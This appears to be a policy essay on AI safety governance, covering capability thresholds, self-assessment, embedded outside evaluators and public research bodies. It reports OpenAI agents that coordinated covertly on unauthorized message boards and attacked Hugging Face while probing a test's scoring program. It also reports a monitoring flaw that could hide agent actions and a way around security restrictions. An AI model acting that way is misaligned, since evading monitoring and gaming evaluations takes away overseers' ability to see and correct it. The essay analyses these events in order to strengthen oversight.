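*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) links mitigations to capability levels. The proposal came out of a two-day workshop with 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking. A developer reaches the first level when losing its AI agents would hurt its research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, it should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems, and be able to detect agents that misuse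 its computing power, for example by starting an unauthorized training run.

At the second level, agents could quickly bring AI systems to catastrophic capabilities, perhaps within a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the compute used to train a frontier model. "Catastrophic" here means able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. By this stage, developers should promptly tell their governments about new catastrophic risks and have security that can stop both well-funded thieves and the AI itself from taking the software.

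Anthropic may already have reached the first level. The Los Angeles Times reports that METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. Without the agents, Anthropic might lose close to half its speed. Losing half its researchers would probably slow it less, since those who stayed would each have twice as much computing power. This is only a rough inference from a newspaper's summary, but it shows how soon a company can reach a threshold.

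Clymer and colleagues describe their levels as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so reaching one doesn't oblige a developer to do anything. They also estimate that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in seven months, so a developer that starts preparing for the next level only after crossing one will probably be late. Clymer and colleagues also advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. Anthropic's August report includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which seems harmless as an extra check but shouldn't count as an independent opinion.

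### Self-assessment in twenty jurisdictions

Governments could take the decision away from developers, but few have done so. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills in 20 places that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not in the United States or China. Of 136 provisions on evaluating AI, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 for an independent third party. A few offer a choice and are counted in both groups.

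Only six of the 136 provisions are binding, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law, require the company that built the model to evaluate it. The other 134 are guidance, plans, unpassed bills or rules for others, so the figure of 90 is not a count of laws that let frontier developers evaluate their own models. Slightly more of the provisions apply to organizations that use AI than to those that provide it. The researchers also counted each section of a document separately, so a long set of guidelines can add more to the count than a short law.

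More troubling, they found that most provisions that name a test don't say what result would count as failing it. Only two provisions, one from the EU and one from UK AISI, call for testing how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is what thresholds such as CB-1 depend on. Under most of these rules, even an independent assessor would have to borrow a threshold from a developer or invent one.

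### Whether developers should judge their own mitigations

Developers have good reasons to make at least the first judgement. They know their safeguards' weaknesses, see attacks as they happen and can respond at once. In the invented example, closing a jailbreak within a week did far more good than raising the stop rate to 99.9%, and a developer that needed an outsider's approval for every repair might take longer than a week. Leaving the decision with the developer also makes it clear who is to blame if the decision is wrong.

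Outside judges have some reason to ask for more tests than the risk justifies, because they lose little when they delay a useful model and may lose their reputation when they approve a dangerous one. If they understand the system less well than its builders do, the additional tests may not even address the main danger.

Even honest developers can misjudge their own safeguards, because people who overlook an attack when they design a safeguard are likely to overlook it again when they test it. Someone with different ideas can find the attack, as the two government institutes did for OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence is also often ambiguous, and commercial pressure can lead a company to interpret it in its own favor. Legal experts told NPR that this pressure may cloud Anthropic's decisions now that a delayed release could lower its share price.

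The two sides are partly talking about different questions. One is the factual question of whether a safeguard stops 99% or 99.9% of attacks. The developer usually has the best evidence on this, and outsiders can check it if they get access. The other is whether 0.1 successful attacks a year is acceptable, which depends on how much danger other people should bear for the sake of the benefits. Knowing about classifiers doesn't qualify anyone to decide that, and the developer has a stake in the answer.

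A developer can reasonably judge its own mitigations when failure would mostly hurt its customers, who can leave, or when the developer can quickly reverse a mistake. Neither condition holds for a pathogen or for stolen weights. The case for an outside decision is therefore much stronger at levels such as CB-2 and Critical, and Amodei seems to accept part of it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Under such laws, someone other than the developers would still need to decide how much residual risk is too much.

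## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Developers hold most of the evidence needed to decide how much residual risk is acceptable. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outside evaluators work on their premises and see some of this evidence, largely because of what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face in July.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, come in to investigate the attack. In a report METR released on August 26, they found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. If so, securing the answers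 would not have prevented the attack.

OpenAI had been slow to notice. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the agents had been using a message board since May 12, lost it in early July, and found another channel three days later. The group also says OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

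OpenAI at first planned for the investigators to spend two days on site. They ended up spending six days there over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, Reuters reported. They still had too much to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The report's counts of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than its account of motives.

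OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

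METR felt this pressure although it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It receives access and free use of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR acknowledges that these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people on the project it was reporting on had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, but it can't easily avoid such ties because only a few dozen organizations worldwide do this work, and most people with the necessary skills have worked with the developers or their staff.

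### A trial of deeper access

From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each also sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them and lent them devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions.

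This is good evidence for embedding evaluators. In three weeks, two people found weaknesses in a system that an outsider with an ordinary account can't see. But OpenAI was already expanding the system, so it might have found some of the weaknesses itself.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on October 22. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

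### The promises of September

Most outside testing before then had been hurried. NPR reports that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release. SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra's biological abilities in five business days but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms because they "have all the bargaining power."

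On September 12, Amodei pledged in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators. According to Reuters, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman made the same pledge and promised "employee-like access". Within days, Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator.

OpenAI then published four areas that it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was to give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible when publication would help attackers, but it also gives the company some control over when bad news comes out. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for evaluators to have broad access,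 control over findings and protection from retaliation.

On September 29, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The accord is one page long and voluntary, and it doesn't specify how to conduct the reviews. A company could apparently keep this promise with a brief review by a consultant of its choice, which would be much less than Amodei and Altman had pledged.

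### The terms of each programme

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce as the first assessors.

Apollo has the most ambitious task. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it, six people will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or the systems that control them. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

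- training did not reward models for this kind of subversion;
- demanding tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them;
- if a model did attempt it, its reasoning would give it away.

Evaluators can test the third claim only from inside a company. Models can recognize tests, so records of ordinary work at OpenAI may be better evidence of how they behave than test results.

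METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to judge alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail and says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes Apollo's terms in more detail than most English-language coverage does.

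| Assessor | Scope | Access to models and staff | Payment, where known | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Anthropic's models | "employee-like"; details unsettled in October | Anthropic pays | Anthropic may comment on and approve new evaluators' reports | NPR; Reuters |
| METR, at Anthropic | risk that remains after mitigation | employee-level | none | METR decides, according to Anthropic | NDTV; Reuters |
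| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | subversion by models, and whether anyone would detect it | agreed models, checkpoints, training data and logs; pre-approved staff | — | two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence | thezvi; Infobae |
| METR, at OpenAI | misaligned behavior in one large training run | checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | none | METR may publish after OpenAI redacts confidential material | thezvi; NPR |
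| Transluce, at OpenAI | quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | a handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and transcripts; pre-approved researchers | none; OpenAI covers computing costs | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Transluce; Mother Jones |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | what happens inside models during training | internal models and systems | — | mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public | thezvi |

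The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the company's managers will see them. It can also take disputes directly to the committee, and it will report publicly what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it.

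METR's task is much narrower than the one it proposed in October, when it asked to analyze internal incidents and to have access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee studying the same questions. According to ITPro, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If there were anything like 80, a study of one training run will miss most of them.

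### "Employee-like access"

Many researchers concluded that OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. An evaluator who knows only the official documents may not learn which problems worry the engineers. thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

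Apollo works under the strictest limits on conversation. If an unapproved OpenAI employee contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, which makes it nearly impossible for the employee to report a problem discreetly. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

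In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of improper information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the investigators' technical contact and now calls Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". Another, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary, since Altman had already promised access.

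The three may have a grievance, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them. But even a justified dismissal could make other employees more cautious with assessors.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company gives access to its most sensitive tools and models where they matter most for checking safety claims. OpenAI also has a legitimate reason not to open every Slack channel to people who may later work with a competitor. The assessors still have less access than employees, but more than most outside testers had a year earlier.

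The dispute continued into December, when Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), a short article on a small news site. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." If the account is accurate, Apollo could settle at most a fraction of its first claim and none of the other three. The complaint does suggest that Apollo's right to describe its working conditions has some value, since Apollo could use that right before the final report.

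### Control over the reports

Developers and evaluators had been arguing about publication since the September pledges. On October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival, so they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from being embedded at two developers at once.

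Anthropic told Reuters that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, while new firms need its approval as they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the whole text, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions.

Anthropic's distinction is awkward because a new firm, though less likely to know what is sensitive, also has the most reason to please the company, since it wants to be invited back. OpenAI's position is easier to defend as long as evaluators can disclose the redactions. METR and Redwood couldn't do so independently after their summer trial.

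Redaction is a problem when a fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For instance, the details of how a company rewards its models during training may explain why they cheat. If those details are redacted, readers see only the conclusion and have to trust the evaluator's judgement, much as readers of a developer's own report have to trust the developer's. The evaluator's judgement is still more credible, because the evaluator doesn't sell the model.

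### Ties between assessor and client

Faculty belongs to Accenture, which does other business with Anthropic. AI safety was a central theme of Accenture's purchase of Faculty, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition*. In a joint announcement with Accenture, Anthropic (2025) described a new business group built around Claude and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use the model. A damning report from Faculty could therefore make it harder for Accenture to sell services based on Claude. When NPR asked about the conflict, Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't mention it.

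Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, says that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". He has a commercial reason to mean it, because a firm that approved a model shortly before a disaster would struggle to sell evaluations again. This incentive protects the public best against failures that people can trace to a particular model, and much less against slow or disputed harms.

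thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several studies, including the attempt to train o3 not to act covertly, so it now assesses models from a company whose methods it has helped to test. That experience makes its researchers better qualified to assess the models, but also less detached.

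### Pooled funds, assignment and accreditation

Pooled funding is the best-known remedy for evaluators' financial dependence on developers. Each developer would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its computing power, and the fund would pay the evaluators. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better than its arrangement with Accenture.

Pooling would achieve little if the developer still chose the evaluator. Suppose an evaluation contract is worth 3 million a year, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it from 10% to 40%. The report then costs the evaluator 0.9 million on average, whether the money comes from the developer or from a fund. The evaluator avoids this loss only if the developer has no influence over who gets the next contract.

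A third body could therefore assign evaluators, at random or in rotation. It would have to understand the work well enough to avoid sending a biology team to assess a monitoring system. Developers would also have an interest in influencing the body, so its funding and appointments would need protection.

Accreditation would set minimum standards of skill and independence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a separate oversight body decide which organizations qualify and keep checking that they still do. These organizations would be licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. The paper also proposes separating the organizations that pay for evaluations from those that carry them out. Accreditation would keep out the worst evaluators, but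 a developer could still pick the most lenient of those that qualified. Strict rules on independence might also exclude much of the current field, including METR.

These remedies don't give anyone a right of access. METR takes no fees but depends on OpenAI for models and records, so pooled funding would hardly change its position there. The money might let it hire more people, but OpenAI would still decide what they could see unless a legal duty or a binding contract required it to give access.

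Kalkar and colleagues also worry that embedding will make evaluation on the developers' terms seem normal. They argue that a verdict should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, and that an update should require a new assessment. Reassessing models that change every few weeks would be a heavy burden, though a lighter one if evaluators stayed inside the company instead of starting again each time. Some of the paper's authors belong to organizations that work on evaluation and could gain business from wider evaluation requirements.

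### Laws on audits

Illinois has gone furthest. Its July 2026 law requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits on catastrophic risk, but only from 2028. If models keep advancing as fast as OpenAI's went from High to Critical, those in use by the first audits may be very different from today's.

California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state designate independent verification organizations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require any developer to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut will choose up to five organizations for a pilot, and Virginia has asked a state commission whether the idea is feasible.

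The FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress, would require large developers to have licensed organizations assess them every six months. Amodei also calls for mandatory audits and embedded evaluators in the second part of his essay, so at least one developer's chief executive supports some kind of legal duty.

The EU relies mainly on companies' promises. Its AI Act recommends outside evaluation of the largest developers' models but doesn't require it, according to NPR. Companies that signed the Code of Practice promised "appropriate" access, which is more than the White House accord offers. An evaluator could cite that promise in a dispute, but the company could interpret "appropriate" differently.

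### What assessors add to mitigation research

Embedded evaluators are well placed to find failures in safeguards that other researchers never see, such as a developer's monitors for its own agents. They are less often able to decide what those safeguards should be or to repair them. OpenAI, for example, chose which training run METR would study. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it can't decide that OpenAI should spend less on monitoring and more on safer training methods.

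After the summer trial, OpenAI made the repairs, as it had after the government institutes tested its biological safeguards. That is reasonable because its engineers know the code, but evaluators need to return and test the repaired system.

Goodfire comes closest to building a remedy, since it will use its tools to help find and correct unwanted behavior during training. Transluce could have a less direct influence. If it finds that OpenAI's tests miss some kinds of deception, researchers will have better tests for comparing mitigations. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to information on how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. That work would be closer to judging whether the mitigations are adequate.

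Even full access would not make up for the weaknesses of present methods. Greenblatt admitted after the Hugging Face investigation that researchers lack good ways to understand what many agents are doing together. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that evaluations have nevertheless produced fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. He also warned that results from one setting are often weak evidence about others.

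Embedding also takes people away from other research. Apollo's six evaluators will spend the equivalent of two working years at OpenAI. Confidentiality can then stop them from applying what they learn there to work outside OpenAI. If Apollo discovers that one of OpenAI's monitors works unusually well, it may be unable to share how the monitor works with Anthropic or with a university group trying to build a better one.

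## What governments and public research bodies can lead

A government doesn't sell AI models, so it has no commercial reason to withhold a good monitor from any developer. It also has knowledge and legal powers that companies and nonprofits lack, but these are of little use without researchers who can apply them. Government funding varies widely, with Britain spending about eight times as much on its AI institute as the United States spends on its own.

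### What only a state has

Some of the facts that mitigation researchers need are secret, which is why Anthropic needed the NNSA's help with its nuclear classifier. Intelligence agencies may also know roughly how many groups want biological weapons and what obstacles they face. Developers have to guess at both when they estimate residual risk. But a government can't publish the evidence for a mitigation that depends on secrets, so few other researchers can check it.

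Governments can also legally require developers to open their models to inspection. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Britain and the US federal government have no such law, so their institutes test what developers agree to share.

Car safety shows why access matters. The American road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The law professor Kevin Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, writes that a separate institute started by insurers runs its own crash tests with a core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists. A team that small can do this because anyone can buy a car and take it apart. Nobody can buy access to the inside of a closed model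 in the same way, so an AI institute needs the developer's consent or a legal right to examine it.

Governments have their clearest advantage in defences outside the model. They can require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders, and they can pay for wastewater monitoring. Models such as GLM-5.3 can turn published security fixes into attacks. A government can order hospitals and power companies to install those fixes sooner, whereas a developer can only warn them. These defences work no matter whose model the attacker used, even if it is a foreign open-weight model that no domestic law can recall. Much of the research behind them doesn't require access to a frontier model, so a public body could lead it now.

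A government also has a better claim than a company to decide how much residual risk the public should bear, because citizens can vote it out. That claim is weaker when the government keeps its reasons secret.

### The British institute

UK AISI had a budget of £66 million in 2025/26. DSIT, the science ministry it belongs to, plans to give it £60 million in each of the next four years, a 9% cut followed by a freeze. Inflation will therefore reduce what the money buys while developers' spending grows. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the same four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is nearly seven times UK AISI's planned budget for the period, and some of it may pay for safety research.

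The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. The narrow count of safety researchers listed 50 there, probably because it left out people who test models for other kinds of risk. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Their careers give the institute unusual knowledge of AI developers and intelligence agencies. But its leaders sometimes assess the work of former colleagues, and Leung advises the head of a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

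Developers agree to give the institute access to unreleased models, and they benefit when its testers find weaknesses. A developer could still end the agreement, and would be most tempted to do so if the institute began recommending against releases.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI also influences the research agenda by funding outside research. Its Challenge Fund supports work on resisting misuse, keeping people in charge of autonomous systems and strengthening society against new threats, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

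The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project's first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The institute funded 60, about one in thirteen of the original applications.

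Several of these projects differ from most of what developers publish. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive. This approach is a form of safety by design, the subject of only two of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted.

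The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including when a system should deliberately forget what it has learned about a user. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. If it works at a useful scale, researchers could better predict what kind of model a training run will produce. None of this work would increase developers' chatbot sales in the next year, so public money is unlikely to be replacing company money for this research.

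The project has £27 million. Even if the first 60 grantees got all of it, they would average £450,000 each, enough to pay for a few researchers but not for large training runs. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or 21% of the total. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, and several foundations.

UK AISI runs the selection, so a researcher whose work might embarrass OpenAI doesn't have to ask OpenAI or an industry body for money. This is an advantage over the AI Safety Fund. But the institute depends on OpenAI for models and for a fifth of the grant money, so it has two reasons not to annoy the company.

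The institute has also lost some of the people who built the programme. Geoffrey Irving and several colleagues left to start Resolution, whose $160 million grant is about twice UK AISI's annual budget. The public still benefits, since the researchers are continuing similar work, but a government can't count on keeping the specialists it trains when a philanthropist is willing to fund a new organization.

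### The American institute

Most frontier developers are American, but the US government's own testers have very little money. The Associated Press puts their budget at $10 million a year. Klyman and colleagues put a company researcher's pay at $335,000, so the budget would cover fewer than 30 such salaries and leave nothing for computing.

The office began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under President Trump. Its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the office's parent agency, is filling in.

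CAISI has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Its staff showed they can do useful work when they found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. If they find similar flaws now, the developer may hear about them, but other researchers can't learn from them.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could help the centre, because being closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a reasonable view, since an office with $10 million can do little to get the attention of a developer or another government department, whereas a president can telephone a chief executive and ask for a model. OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

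Critics worry that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the industry. The informality makes this worse, since there may be no record of who asked for a change. Regular publication would offer some protection, because outsiders could notice if a report was late or suddenly milder. Without it, the centre could become more prominent and still tell the public nothing about mitigations.

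Trump has created a Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff, to keep America ahead in AI. He has also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. An official who told this White House that an American model should stay off the market would be taking a risk.

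Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asks what government testing is for if developers also hire outside evaluators. Governments can test for threats that only secret intelligence reveals, such as intelligence about weapons programmes, which private evaluators can't normally see. They can also test every developer's model in the same way, which makes the results easier to compare than when developers choose their own evaluators. CAISI is too small to do much of either.

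### Nvidia's gift of computing power

On October 14, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia promised to donate computing power for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia values the gift at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, which is five times CAISSI's budget. Universities and other researchers across the country will get most of the computing power. The rest will support work at Imperial College London and at two university-led laboratories, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London.

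Assuming that an hour on a high-end chip costs roughly $2.50, $50 million buys 20 million hours, enough to run about 2,300 chips all year. That is more than seven times as many chips as Princeton announced it would buy in 2024. Researchers could use them to train more than 25 models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* at once, but they couldn't repeat such experiments on a frontier model. The whole five-year gift is slightly more than Google spent on compute for Gemini Ultra in 2023.

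The terms favour Nvidia. It will pay for the computing power through British cloud companies that use its chips and belong to its partner programme. The research will focus on secure agents, the security of open models and defences against real threats, and some of it will use Nvidia's OpenShell software. Nvidia also has substantial business interests to protect in Britain, where the asset manager BlackRock planned to spend up to £500 million refitting data centres for Nvidia's equipment.

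The research still has some value. Nvidia sells chips to many AI companies, so it has little reason to favour one developer's safeguards over another's, though it wouldn't welcome a finding that the world should build fewer data centres. The company has yet to agree on the providers, technical design and commercial terms. More important for mitigation research, the chips don't come with access to closed models, so researchers will mostly use them on open ones.

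### Proposals for new public bodies

Neither institute has the money to run a frontier laboratory. Several writers have therefore proposed new research bodies, which differ greatly in cost and in what they would need from developers.

| Proposal | Cost | Access to models | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | billions, according to Wallsten | its own models, or ones that developers submit | countries won't pool technology with military and commercial value |
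| IPCC for AI | much less than a CERN | mainly published research | it would summarize research on mitigations, not produce it |
| RAND for AI | about $12 million a year | none | it couldn't test whether a mitigation works |
| Research commons | no estimate | the most advanced models | companies would have to agree to share them |

A "CERN for AI" would copy the European physics laboratory where countries pool money for particle accelerators. About 12,000 researchers from more than 70 countries take part in CERN's work. Frazier argues that CERN succeeded because of conditions that AI lacks. A few neighbouring European countries with similar values founded it soon after the Second World War. Its convention rules out military work, and its discoveries had little immediate commercial value. Members pay according to the size of their economies and have one vote each, with no guarantee of getting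 the money back as contracts. Several closed national laboratories and sent the staff to CERN.

Frazier expects governments to withhold their best researchers, data and chips from the laboratory because they regard AI as a source of military and economic power. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and its laws bar even Japanese citizens from sensitive research it sponsors. Members might also disagree about whether the laboratory should only assess models or also develop ways to make them safer.

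This argument is convincing against a shared laboratory that trains frontier models, but less so against one that works only on mitigations, which would need fewer chips and reveal fewer military secrets. Britain loses nothing if France has better DNA screening too, and probably gains. Alignment research would be harder to share, because a method that makes agents do what their users intend also makes them better at military and commercial work.

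Frazier prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which would bring experts together at fixed intervals to agree on what the research shows. The *International AI Safety Report* already does much of this, with over 100 expert authors and the support of more than 30 countries. Governments can use it to learn which safeguards have good evidence for them, but others have to produce that evidence.

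In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Scott Wallsten (2026) proposes a much smaller institute modelled on the RAND Corporation. Over about 15 years, RAND and researchers connected with it worked out the basic ideas of nuclear strategy, such as deterrence. The new institute would have about 14 resident scholars and an endowment that its donors couldn't take back. The endowment would need to be about $300 million if the institute spent 4% of it a year.

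Wallsten wants this independence because other bodies have proved fragile. The US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years, and Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. He thinks his institute could do without access to models or training data because it would study companies' and governments' incentives. It could study whether safety frameworks change companies' behavior without that access, but it is also meant to establish agreed facts after an incident, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed OpenAI's transcripts to do that. Fifteen years is also a long time to wait for ideas in such a fast-moving field.

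In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski proposes a research commons, where scientists from many institutions could use frontier-scale computing power and the most advanced models. He argues that safety depends on people finding and correcting mistakes, and that too few can do so while a handful of companies decide who may work on the best models. He concedes that a commons would never match the largest developers' budgets, but thinks scarcity could push researchers towards methods that the companies overlook.

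Frazier doesn't say what such a body would cost, but as a rough guide he reports the cost of a congressional task force's plan for a National AI Research Resource, which would give American researchers computing power and data. The plan would have cost $2.6 billion at the start and a little under $1 billion a year. It would have served about 19,000 people, at roughly $50,000 per person per year, which is useful for studying open models but far short of frontier scale. Frazier adds that Congress would expect such a body to help America compete, even if that meant less research on risks.

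Some universities are already pooling their efforts. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt among founding members of Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium* (2026) describes a group that the White House announced in October. A consortium can share chips among its members without any developer's permission, but it can't share Claude's weights. A commons would therefore need either cooperative developers or its own frontier model. If it built a model, it would have to protect the weights from theft while giving hundreds of scientists access to them.

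### Whether governments are neutral

Governments are probably more neutral than developers about which company's safeguards work best, and people who distrust developers often want governments to lead because they expect that neutrality. But governments are much less neutral about whether their own country's AI industry should succeed. An American institute has some reason to be harder on a Chinese model than on OpenAI's, so other countries may discount its findings.

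Britain is in an easier position. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* describes it as home to no major AI developer, although the American-owned Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. British politicians still influence the AI Security Institute. They changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Unveils New UK Partnerships at London Tech Week* reports. The institute kept working on alignment, and its Alignment Project began after the name change, but a later government could cut this work.

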